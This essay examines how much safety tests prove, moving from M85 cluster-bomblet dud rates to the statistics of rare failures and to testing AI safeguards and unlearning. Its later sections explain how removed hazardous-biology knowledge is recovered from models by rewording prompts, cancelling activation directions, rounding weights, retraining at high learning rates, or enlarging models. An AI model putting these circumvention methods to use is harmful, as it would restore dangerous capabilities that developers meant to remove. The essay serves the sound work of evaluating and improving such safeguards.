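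The argument for this definition is that an unarmed dud should be safe, because the M85's locking pin is supposed to hold the slide in place until the bomblet spins very fast. Norwegian researchers expected to confirm this when they put unarmed duds in cement mixers, but about a fifth of the M85s exploded. They also found that one light hammer blow could arm an inert bomblet held by its ribbon.

It still makes some sense to treat the two kinds of dud differently. Unarmed duds are generally less sensitive, according to Dullum, and only 2.4 percent of the unarmed M85s exploded when the researchers dropped them 12 metres onto a steel floor. But the 2006 firings left 9 armed duds, and 18 unarmed ones later exploded in the mixers. Counting only the armed duds would have missed two-thirds of the duds now known to be dangerous.

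The definition is most misleading in comparisons. In a 2007 letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, Israel Military Industries compared the M85's hazardous dud rate of 0.06 percent with rates of 20 to 40 percent for American bomblets, which were evidently overall dud rates. In Lebanon, about half of the M85 duds from shells that had opened normally were armed. By the manufacturer's definition, the hazardous dud rate there was about 5 percent, more than 80 times what the company claimed. Before comparing two failure rates, a judge should find out what the testers counted as a failure in each.

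### Shells that failed to open

A bomblet can also fail because its carrier shell did not open properly. The shell's fuze may be faulty, or a tired crew may set it wrongly. On a steep slope, a small error in map reading can make the shell open too close to the ground for the bomblets to arm.

King and colleagues left shells that had not opened normally out of their dud rates for Lebanon, which lowered the field figures and made the gap between test and field results look smaller. At the three sites with firm results, these were 4 of the 12 shells. The Norwegian figure, by contrast, covers every bomblet in all 192 shells.

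These failures can cause more duds than faults in the bomblets themselves. In the three shells that opened badly at Bafliyah, 29 percent of the bomblets were duds. If one shell in ten failed like that and only 1 percent of the bomblets in the other nine were duds, the overall dud rate would be 3.8 percent, and most of the duds would come from the failed shells. Kenneth Israel's task force therefore treated a munition's reliability as the product of the reliabilities of the gun or aircraft, the container and the bomblet. A judge should check which parts of the system the testers assumed would work.

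### Merged results

To reach its merged figure of 1.9 percent for the M85, Britain must have given about three-quarters of the weight to the 2.3 percent from the range test in Norway and the rest to the 0.74 percent from acceptance tests.

An acceptance test checks shells fresh from the factory, while the firings in Norway checked shells that Britain already held in its stores. Merging the results would be reasonable if the tests had measured the same thing under the same conditions, because a larger sample gives a more precise answer. But the merged figure hides the difference between the two results, which an engineer needs to find out whether shells deteriorate in storage, and a commander about to fire stored shells needs the 2.3 percent figure.

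The British government also changed how it described its results. In 2003, according to Hansard, the minister told Parliament that acceptance tests had confirmed a maximum failure rate of 2 percent. By 2007, the government was describing about 2 percent as the average for all firings. Anyone given a figure that combines several results should ask for each result separately, with its number of demands and test conditions.

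### How much of the gap these causes explain

These causes do not explain most of the difference between the 1.11 percent dud rate in the Norwegian test and the 10.7 percent rate at the three sites in Lebanon. The definition of a dud and the merging of tests do not contribute to it, because both figures count all duds and the Norwegian figure comes from a single test. Counting the badly opened shells would make the difference larger.

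Soft ground cannot be the main explanation either. King and colleagues judged conditions in Lebanon favourable to the M85. The ground was mostly hard and lightly vegetated, the ammunition had been well kept, and the Israeli crews were not under fire.

Strain from the gun could explain some of the difference. If the dud rate kept rising at the pace seen between the two Norwegian charges, it would reach about 2 percent at 930 metres per second. It might rise faster, because the Norwegian dud rate went up once the shells spun at more than about 160 turns per second, and the largest charge spins them at more than 200. But nobody has published evidence that strain alone could raise it to 10 percent, and King and colleagues do not know which charges the Israeli crews used.

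In the Norwegian test, 1 percent of bomblets never armed and 0.1 percent became armed duds. In Lebanon each figure was about 5 percent, so bomblets failed more often both before and after arming. If the self-destruct device had failed only 26 percent of the time, about one bomblet in five must have failed to explode on impact, which is hard to believe on stony ground. It seems more likely that the device, or the detonator it shares with the impact fuze, was much less reliable in the Israeli bomblets than in the Norwegian ones. The Israeli bomblets dated from 1990, about seven years before those in the Norwegian test, but King and colleagues doubt that age made much difference. Firing Israeli bomblets on the Norwegian range would have shown how much of the difference in failure rates was due to the bomblets themselves.

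A rough comparison with other ammunition would have given a buyer reason to question the claim of 0.06 percent for the M85, even though its fuze is better than the simplest bomblet fuzes. From several hundred thousand observed shots, Dullum lists dud rates of 1 percent for hand grenades, 5 percent for 105 mm tank shells, 9 percent for 84 mm anti-tank rounds and 33 percent for artillery flares. All of these have more sophisticated and expensive fuzes than most bomblets. He therefore finds a bomblet dud rate above 10 percent unsurprising and thinks that less than 1 percent may be too much to expect from the simplest fuzes.

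### What better tests could fix

Testing has strengths that a field survey lacks. The Norwegians knew how many bomblets they had fired, and by changing the charge while keeping the ground the same, they found that larger charges produce more duds. They could also collect the duds and see crimped slots and bent tabs. Test results can also show which of two designs is better. The M85 did much better in Lebanon than the older American bomblets, as its test results would have led buyers to expect, though King and colleagues cannot tell whether the self-destruct device was the reason. A bad result in easy conditions is strong evidence against a safeguard, though a good result proves much less.

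A government could fix the counting problems without new firings by publishing the numbers of bomblets, armed duds, unarmed duds and failed shells for each charge. Readers could then calculate whichever rate they need. To cover strain, testers could try every combination of gun and charge that crews will use in war.

Testers could also measure the backup layer on its own by disabling the impact fuze. Out of 1,000 bomblets modified this way, about 990 would arm and depend on the self-destruct device, compared with 35 in the whole Norwegian test. An AI developer can do this more easily, by passing thousands of harmful replies straight to the output filter.

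Better tests could only partly solve the problem of ground conditions. Testers could fire onto mud, snow and several kinds of vegetation, but they would then have to dig out the live duds, which is slow and dangerous. They could never try every combination of ground, slope and weather. Leon Springer, who directed the US Army's fuze management office, told a meeting of experts in 2007 that tests cannot economically cover all conditions of use, and that no test is an adequate substitute for actual ageing. Test ranges also cannot reproduce the mistakes that crews make when they are frightened.

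Rules can also discourage governments from running harder tests. In 2001 the US Defense Department set a goal that 99 percent of bomblets in future weapons work. Kenneth Israel's task force warned that the goal had made it risky to collect data in difficult conditions, because others could mistake the higher failure rates for a breach of the policy.

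## What a test sample can prove

Even a test that perfectly reproduced the conditions of use would cover only some of the demands a safeguard will meet, and the safeguard might by chance do better or worse on those than on the rest. Statisticians can calculate how large this chance error is likely to be. The simplest calculation assumes that the tested demands are a random sample of the real ones and that the safeguard succeeds or fails on each independently of the others.

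### A run without failures

A safeguard with a failure rate of p works on n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the probability of 100 successes in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so seeing 100 successes is weak evidence that the rate is lower. The probability of 299 successes in a row at the same rate is just under 5 percent, so a tester who sees 299 can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

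To find the bound for a clean run of any length, the tester sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e⁻³ is about 0.05. The bound is therefore roughly 3/n, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many clean trials. It is about 1 percent after 300 clean trials and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. If testers applied this rule to many safeguards that each failed exactly 1 percent of the time, they would wrongly pass about one in 20. The probability that a particular safeguard meets the limit is a different figure, because it also depends on what the testers knew about the safeguard beforehand.

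### When some trials fail

If s of the n trials fail, the tester looks for the failure rate at which s or fewer failures would have only a 5 percent chance. That means solving this equation for p, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to s

King and colleagues give the number of trials needed to claim various limits with 95 percent confidence.

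| Claimed limit | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 157 | 208 | 257 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |
| 0.06% | 4,992 | 7,905 | 10,491 | 12,921 |

If a tester who sees failures extends the sample to the size in the next column, as the table seems to allow, a bad product gets several chances to pass. For example, a tester might start with 299 bomblets and extend the test to 473, 628 and finally 773 if necessary. A bomblet with a dud rate of exactly 1 percent would pass at one of those four points about 11 percent of the time, not 5 percent. A judge should therefore ask whether the tester fixed the sample size in advance.

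### The Norwegian test

The Norwegians counted 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets. If the bomblets failed independently, the 95 percent interval for the dud rate runs from about 0.9 to 1.3 percent. If the true rate were outside that range, a count as far from the expected number as 104 would have been unlikely.

Norway's limit of 1 percent lies inside the interval, so one of the largest tests of its kind could not show whether the M85 met it. If the true dud rate were exactly 1 percent, a test of this size would produce 104 or more duds about one time in six. Testers who fire 10,000 bomblets can claim a rate below 1 percent only if they find at most 83 duds. A bomblet with a true dud rate of 0.9 percent would meet the limit, but testers would have to fire about 27,000 to have a 50 percent chance of proving it.

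The Norwegian results also fall far short of supporting the manufacturer's claim that only 0.06 percent of bomblets become armed duds. At that rate, the Norwegians should have found about six armed duds, but they found nine. Chance would produce nine or more about 12 percent of the time, so the result does not refute the claim. To support it, a sample of 10,000 could contain at most one armed dud.

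The Norwegian test rules out a rate of 10 percent for the conditions on that range, because that rate would have left about 940 duds. The Lebanon surveys found 42 duds among 392 bomblets, which gives an interval of about 8 to 14 percent. This is far above the Norwegian interval, so sampling error cannot explain the difference between the two results. Testing ten times as many bomblets, fired with the same charges onto the same gravel, would have narrowed the Norwegian interval to about 1.04 to 1.17 percent, but that interval still would not have applied to Lebanon.

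### Bomblets from one shell, prompts from one template

Bomblets from the same shell spin at the same speed, leave the shell at the same height and usually come from the same batch. If one fails, the others are more likely to fail too, so testing 49 bomblets from one shell gives less information than testing 49 from different shells.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by a *design effect*:

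design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 if the trials are independent to 1 if all the trials in a cluster succeed or fail together. If ρ were 0.05 for the Norwegian shells, the design effect would be 1 + 48 × 0.05 = 3.4. The 9,408 bomblets would then be worth about 2,770 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 0.7 to 1.6 percent. Even if each shell's bomblets had all worked or all failed, the test would amount to 192 trials with about two failures, and the interval's upper end would still be below 4 percent.

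The Lebanon figures are more vulnerable to clustering because they come from only eight shells. With the same ρ of 0.05, their interval would be about 6 to 18 percent, still well above the Norwegian one.

The correction can be much larger for AI tests, because testers often write a few templates and fill each with many subjects. Suppose a tester builds 1,000 harmful prompts from 20 templates, 50 from each, and the model refuses them all.

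| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 14% |

These bounds are approximate, and the tester cannot tell from the clean run which row applies, because only failures can show whether they come singly or in groups. This may partly explain the odd finding in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) that seeing some failures can allow confidence in a low failure rate to keep growing towards certainty. Someone testing an AI safeguard could estimate ρ from an earlier model that failed more often, or write more templates with fewer prompts each.

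### The cost of proving very low rates

Aircraft engineers often have to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years. But nobody can show by testing that a system meets this limit. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

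Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and project the improvement forward. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

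The other shortcut is to run several independently written programs and use the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in a million and their failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers can miss this correlation in more reliable programs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times as often as independence implies, yet a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure.

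Stacked AI safeguards raise the same difficulty. If two layers each miss one harmful request in 1,000, multiplying their miss rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But if a developer tested the combined system on 100,000 harmful requests and found no misses, the result would show only that the joint rate is below three in 100,000, which is 30 times the calculated rate. The developer would need to test about three million requests, again with no misses, to support the calculated rate directly.

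Such a test is at least conceivable for an AI model. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would cover over a million years of operation. A flight computer that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to cover the same period. A developer can send a model millions of prompts without waiting for users to write them. But somebody also has to decide whether each answer is a failure, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the test.

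Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers let engineers simulate very long tests, so doubts about the test equipment and the means of recognising a wrong answer increasingly limit what the results can prove. If a grading program recognises only half of a model's harmful answers, a clean run of n tests supports an upper bound of about 6/n on the rate of harmful answers, rather than 3/n. If it cannot recognise a working weapons protocol, even a million clean results are no evidence that the model won't produce one.

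### What prior evidence adds

A judge usually has some information about a safeguard before seeing test results. The developer may have built similar safeguards before, or may have reasons to think the method is sound. Bayesian statistics combines a prior belief about the failure rate, based on this information, with the test results by giving more weight to the failure rates that make those results more probable.

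A short test can justify only limited confidence in a program's long-term reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with almost no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing. That observer can give it only a 50 percent chance of running for another t hours without failing. To be equally confident that it will run for a million hours after watching it for just 1,000, the observer must start out nearly that confident. In one of their examples, the observer has to give the program a 46 percent chance of running that long before the test, which then adds only four percentage points.

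A developer's good record does not justify much confidence either. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and the judge had no opinion about the method beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a 92 percent chance. This calculation assumes the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

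Prior evidence is more useful for moderate claims. A judge might be able to say only "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent", which leaves open how likely each particular rate is. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to self-driving cars, fills in the rest in whichever way gives the least favourable answer. If the judge wants to claim a rate below 1 percent, the worst case consistent with that belief is an 80 percent chance that the rate is 0.1 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is just above 1 percent. After n clean trials, the probability that the claim is true is at least:

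0.8 × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

The judge's confidence reaches 95 percent after 173 clean trials, compared with the 299 needed without the prior. But the same prior does not help with a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1 percent. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly 0.1 percent or very slightly above it, and no practical test can distinguish the two, so the judge remains 80 percent confident however many trials succeed.

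*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a relatively strong prior could reduce the testing needed for self-driving cars to a feasible level. But that reduction is only as trustworthy as the prior. For example, British commanders in Iraq confidently assumed a dud rate of 0.74 percent, but that figure came from factory-fresh shells.

The test records also need to show the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can fail by braking a car needlessly or by not braking when it should. They find that a log that counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. An AI developer's log is similar if it counts needless refusals and harmful answers together.

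### What 100,000 conversations can reveal

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested OpenAI models on roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' exchanges with older versions of ChatGPT. The models wrote new final replies, and another model graded them for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. One case in a sample of that size is a rate of 0.001 percent. But, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, a behaviour has to occur at a rate of about 0.003 percent for the sample to have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one case.

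A rate of 0.003 percent means 30,000 cases in a billion conversations. A developer could find no cases in the sample and still have that many after release. Finding one case would not measure the rate well either, because the 95 percent interval would run from about 250 to 56,000 cases per billion conversations.

The sample shows even less about a safeguard that few of the conversations test. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request, 100,000 conversations contain only 100 such requests. If none of them produces a harmful answer, the developer can conclude that harmful answers occur in fewer than 0.003 percent of conversations, but the safeguard could still fail on up to about 3 percent of harmful requests. If harmful requests became ten times as common, harmful answers could become ten times as common too, with no change in the safeguard.

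Testers can learn more from the same number of trials through *importance sampling*, which means oversampling the requests most likely to cause failures and then weighting the results by how often such requests occur in use. Suppose one harmful request in 1,000 uses a certain disguise, and a tester uses that disguise in half of a 10,000-request sample. If 10 of the 5,000 disguised requests get past the safeguard, its failure rate on them is 0.2 percent, which adds 0.2 percent × 0.001 = 0.0002 percent to the overall rate. An ordinary sample of 10,000 would have contained about ten disguised requests and probably no failures among them.

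*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, describes such a method for drones and self-driving cars. A statistical model learns where failures are likely, and the tester draws part of the sample from there and the rest from normal operation, in case the model is wrong. The paper states that the resulting bound depends on an accurate description of normal operation. A car maker can record how people drive, but an AI developer can only guess how often users will try a particular disguise after release, and cannot give any weight to a disguise that nobody has thought of.

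### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A sample with no failures may still contain near misses. For a given prompt, a developer can calculate the probability that a model's next word will be a secret password, for example, even if the model never outputs it during the test. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues published a method that uses the highest of these probabilities in a sample to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

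The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It plots each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored at least as high, fits a straight line and extends it to rarer prompts. In an invented example, the worst of 1,000 test prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the password, so the test would almost certainly not reveal it. The highest score rises by 0.7 with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt's forecast chance of revealing the password is then about 0.1 percent among 10,000 prompts, 3 percent among 100,000 and 18 percent among a million.

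*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows when such forecasts go wrong. If the scores do follow a straight line, the method tends to overestimate the worst case, which is the safer error. But it can underestimate badly when the larger set contains a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test missed, because the ten highest scores then all come from ordinary prompts. On toxic prompts from WildChat, the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The score was crude, since it measured only the chance that a reply would begin with a word on a blocklist. Still, a judge should not treat a reassuring forecast as an upper limit.

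One remedy is to train the model until its worst cases are easier to forecast. Researchers tried this on a small language model that had a password to protect. Of the attack prompts they used, 0.32 percent were of an especially dangerous kind. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while the larger set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold on passwords the model had not seen in training, and made the worst leaks far less likely.

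An earlier version of the experiment had no rule against raising the risk, and its forecasts improved partly because the model got worse. The forecasts' squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Anyone offered a more predictable model should therefore check its actual failure rate too. Schwarzer and Niekum have also trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

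Forecasts of rare failures are especially sensitive to differences between testing and use. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart once there are enough prompts. When they drew the password test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the later prompts from the other families, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training still reduced the error about as much as before, but only because they could train on samples of the later attacks. A developer may not have such samples before release.

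## Testing unlearning and capability removal

A developer who claims to have removed a capability is claiming more than a low failure rate on a sample of requests. The capability should also be absent when the model gets requests that no tester thought of and, once the developer releases the weights, in copies that other people have altered. Testers cannot establish this by asking more questions, so they have to find out whether the knowledge is still in the model.

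### Ways to remove knowledge

Most unlearning methods start from a finished model and train it further. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text it is learning from. The simplest unlearning methods do the opposite for the forget set. *Gradient difference*, for example, minimises

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

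This raises the loss on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set. The developer chooses α to set how strongly training protects other knowledge. The loss on the forget set can rise without limit, and pushing it too high leaves a model that cannot write sensible text on any subject.

Another approach disturbs the model's internal representations of a topic. As a language model reads, each layer turns every token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers for the next layer to work with. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) trains the model to produce meaningless numbers when it reads about the forbidden topic. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give the first term of its objective, and a second term protects the retain set:

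L = E over forget texts [ Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² ] + α · E over retain texts [ Σₜ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² ]

E means the average, h(t) is the model's current list of numbers for token t, and h₀(t) is the original model's list for the same token. The vector u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push along it. The first term pulls the model's numbers for forbidden text towards a meaningless point, while the second keeps its numbers for other text close to the original ones. The formula doesn't require the model to lose any facts, because sending noise to later layers is enough to lower the loss.

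Filtering works earlier, by keeping the knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology. A simple search flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the total. The strict version of the filter discarded all of these. In the milder version, a small classifier examined the flagged documents from the last part of the training data and returned the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, but a developer has to train a model from scratch to benefit from it.

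*Distillation* combines the two ideas. The developer unlearns a topic in one model, then trains a second model, starting from random weights, to imitate the first. The second model should pick up little of the forbidden knowledge because the first no longer shows it. Bruce Lee and colleagues tried this in 2025, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, they used models of at most 500 million parameters and tested them against at most 500 steps of retraining. Distillation also costs about as much as training the original model (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026, *RepSelect*).

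### Why a quiz is not enough

The usual test of unlearning in biology is WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but resembles what someone would need to make a biological weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25 percent. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, before and after unlearning with RMU. Its WMDP-Bio score fell from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by one point, to 57.1 percent.

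These results would look the same whether unlearning had removed the facts from the weights or the facts were still there and something stopped the model from using them. Łucki and colleagues also trained the original model to refuse questions on the topic, which is not meant to remove any knowledge. That model scored 27.9 percent, so refusal training appeared slightly more thorough than unlearning on the quiz.

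*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a stricter definition of removal, under which the weights after unlearning must reveal nothing about the removed fact. For example, if a model has truly lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights would not predictably differ had the organization been founded in 1949 instead. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so testers look for signs that the answer is still there.

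Quiz scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score 46 percent on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also wrote a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

### Rewording the questions

The easiest way to look for hidden knowledge is to change how the question is asked. A tester can change its format, spread it over a conversation or put a few solved examples before it. Deeb and Roger report that after one early attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, other researchers recovered information just by changing the question format. The unlearning method RMU withstood many automated attempts to find a wording that worked, but people got past it with conversations they wrote themselves.

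If a reworded prompt recovers the removed answers without supplying them, the knowledge is still in the model, and anyone who can type a message can reach it. Failing to find such a prompt is evidence only about the wordings tried. A large sample allows a tight confidence bound, but it still provides little evidence about kinds of prompts it didn't include.

### Looking inside the model

A tester with access to the weights can check whether the model holds an answer that it does not give. One probe, the *logit lens*, reads the numbers from a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and checks which answer they rank highest. On the RMU model, this probe scored at most 31.8 percent at any layer, which suggested that the knowledge was gone.

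The unlearned model still held the biology knowledge. Łucki and colleagues compared its internal activity with the original model's and found directions that unlearning had added. When they cancelled these directions as the unlearned model ran, its biology score returned to 64.7 percent, against 64.4 before unlearning, a negligible difference of about four questions. They changed no weights, so the model must have held the knowledge all along. The probe missed the knowledge because it looked for a readable answer, which the model could not produce from the facts it held.

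*Activation patching* avoids part of this problem by using the original model to test what the unlearned model's activations still contain. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) give the original model a question and measure the probability it assigns to the right answer. They then replace the activations at one layer with those from the unlearned model. If the answer remains as likely as before, the activations still carry the fact. If its log-probability drops, they compare the drop with the one caused by activations from a model never trained on the fact. For example, if the unlearned model's activations cause a drop of 0.5 and the other model's cause a drop of 2.0, the erasure score for that layer is 0.25. The final score averages over the layers that matter and runs from 0 for intact to 1 for erased.

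In a comparison of 20 measures, this score was the best at distinguishing 30 models trained on a set of facts from 30 that were not trained on them. Given one model from each group, it would rank them correctly about 97 percent of the time. But the facts came from fictitious biographies, and the models had only about 1 billion parameters. The method also needs a reference model trained without the forbidden data, which a developer who chose unlearning over retraining does not have.

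A probe can show that knowledge remains in a model after unlearning, but it cannot show that the knowledge is gone, because the knowledge may be stored in a form the probe cannot read.

### Rounding the weights

People often round a model's weights to run it on cheaper hardware. A 4-bit version allows each weight only 16 values. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the allowed values are 0.1 apart, both round to 0.5 and the change disappears. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites evidence that rounding can restore supposedly unlearned knowledge in this way.

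If a model regains knowledge after rounding its weights, it had that knowledge before, because rounding adds no knowledge. This failure is particularly worrying for open-weight models, since a user could cause it without meaning to. A model that passes the test may only have undergone a larger change, which somebody could still reverse by other means. Lee and colleagues note that rounding can also make a model write worse, which lowers some scores regardless of what it knows, so a falling score doesn't prove deeper forgetting either.

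### Relearning tests

A *relearning test* trains the unlearned model a little further and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. Because the extra training might teach the facts again, Deeb and Roger chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They unlearned all of them, then in each run retrained the model on 628 and tested it on the other 157.

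They applied this test to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Their measure was the *recovery rate*:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in the model's original training, or *pretraining*, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. This rate slightly overstates recovery, because a model that knows nothing still guesses a quarter of the answers correctly. If the original model scored 64 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean that about 80 percent of its advantage over guessing had returned.

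The researchers also checked that the test could find facts they knew were hidden in a model. They taught the model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the birthdays from 98 to 35 percent, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83 percent.

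A model can relearn removed knowledge from text on other topics. In the experiments by Łucki and colleagues, training on ten examples from outside the forget set raised the RMU model's biology score to 61.6 percent. Knowledge can therefore return by accident, as Siddiqui and colleagues warned.

If retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts also brings back the answers to held-out facts, the unlearning method had hidden those facts rather than removed them. A failure to recover the answers is evidence only about the kind and amount of retraining that the tester tried. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method could hide each fact separately, so that retraining on some would not expose the others. Their test also does not work for skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent facts.

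### Changing the learning rate

The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained protected models at several learning rates and counted the steps until each model scored above 60 percent on WMDP-Bio. None of the earlier methods they tested prevented relearning once they varied the rate. The table gives some of their results. All the models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B except the filtered one, which comes from *Deep Ignorance*.

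| Model | Score before retraining | Lowest learning rate tried | Highest learning rate tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 60.7% after 93 steps | 60.9% after 10 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 65.1% after 23 steps |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 44.4% after 510 steps | 62.4% after 50 steps |
| TAR, designed to resist tampering | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 61.8% after 66 steps |
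| Filtered training data | 40.8% | 47.6% after 510 steps | 61.8% after 126 steps |

A tester who tried only the lowest rate would have concluded that TAR was almost immune. At the highest rate, a model protected with RMU needed only 23 steps, compared with 10 for an unprotected model.

This test measures something different from the test with held-out facts. The unprotected model started at 48.2 percent, so retraining it to 60 percent must have taught it something, whether biology or a better way of answering the quiz. The step counts therefore show how much retraining someone needs to obtain a capable model, but not how much of the model's knowledge unlearning had hidden. For an open-weight release, the amount of retraining may be more useful to know.

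Rosati and colleagues also designed a defence that leaves the knowledge in place but makes further training either ineffective or ruinous to the model. When applied strongly enough, it held at every learning rate they tried. But they also prove that a skilled attacker can undo any defence of this type by enlarging the model, and that the resources needed grow only in proportion to the model's size. Undoing the defence on a small model with 360 million parameters required enlarging it to four to ten times its size, depending on the defence's strength. They recommend such defences against accidents and unskilled attackers, but not against a determined state.

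### The evidence for filtering

The best results for removal come from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, filtering text about hazardous biology out of the data for some of them. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. They then retrained these models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps, and the models resisted relearning the material far better than models protected after training. Retraining on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores at all, but it quickly weakened *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a topic.

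Resistance over 10,000 steps is hard to reconcile with the 126 steps in the table above. The learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between the two that Rosati and colleagues tried on the filtered model. The scoring may explain some of it, since O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that a model could guess from the options. The retraining text could matter too. Someone could settle the question by running both sets of retraining and scoring each result with both quizzes.

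Even the less favourable result suggests that filtering helps. The filtered model had not reached 60 percent after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate tried on it, whereas the RMU model passed that score in about 30 steps at the same rate. But these models were weak, trained only until the unfiltered one scored 50 percent on WMDP-Bio. A more capable model might work out more of the missing knowledge from what the filter left in.

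### Unlearning that lasts longer

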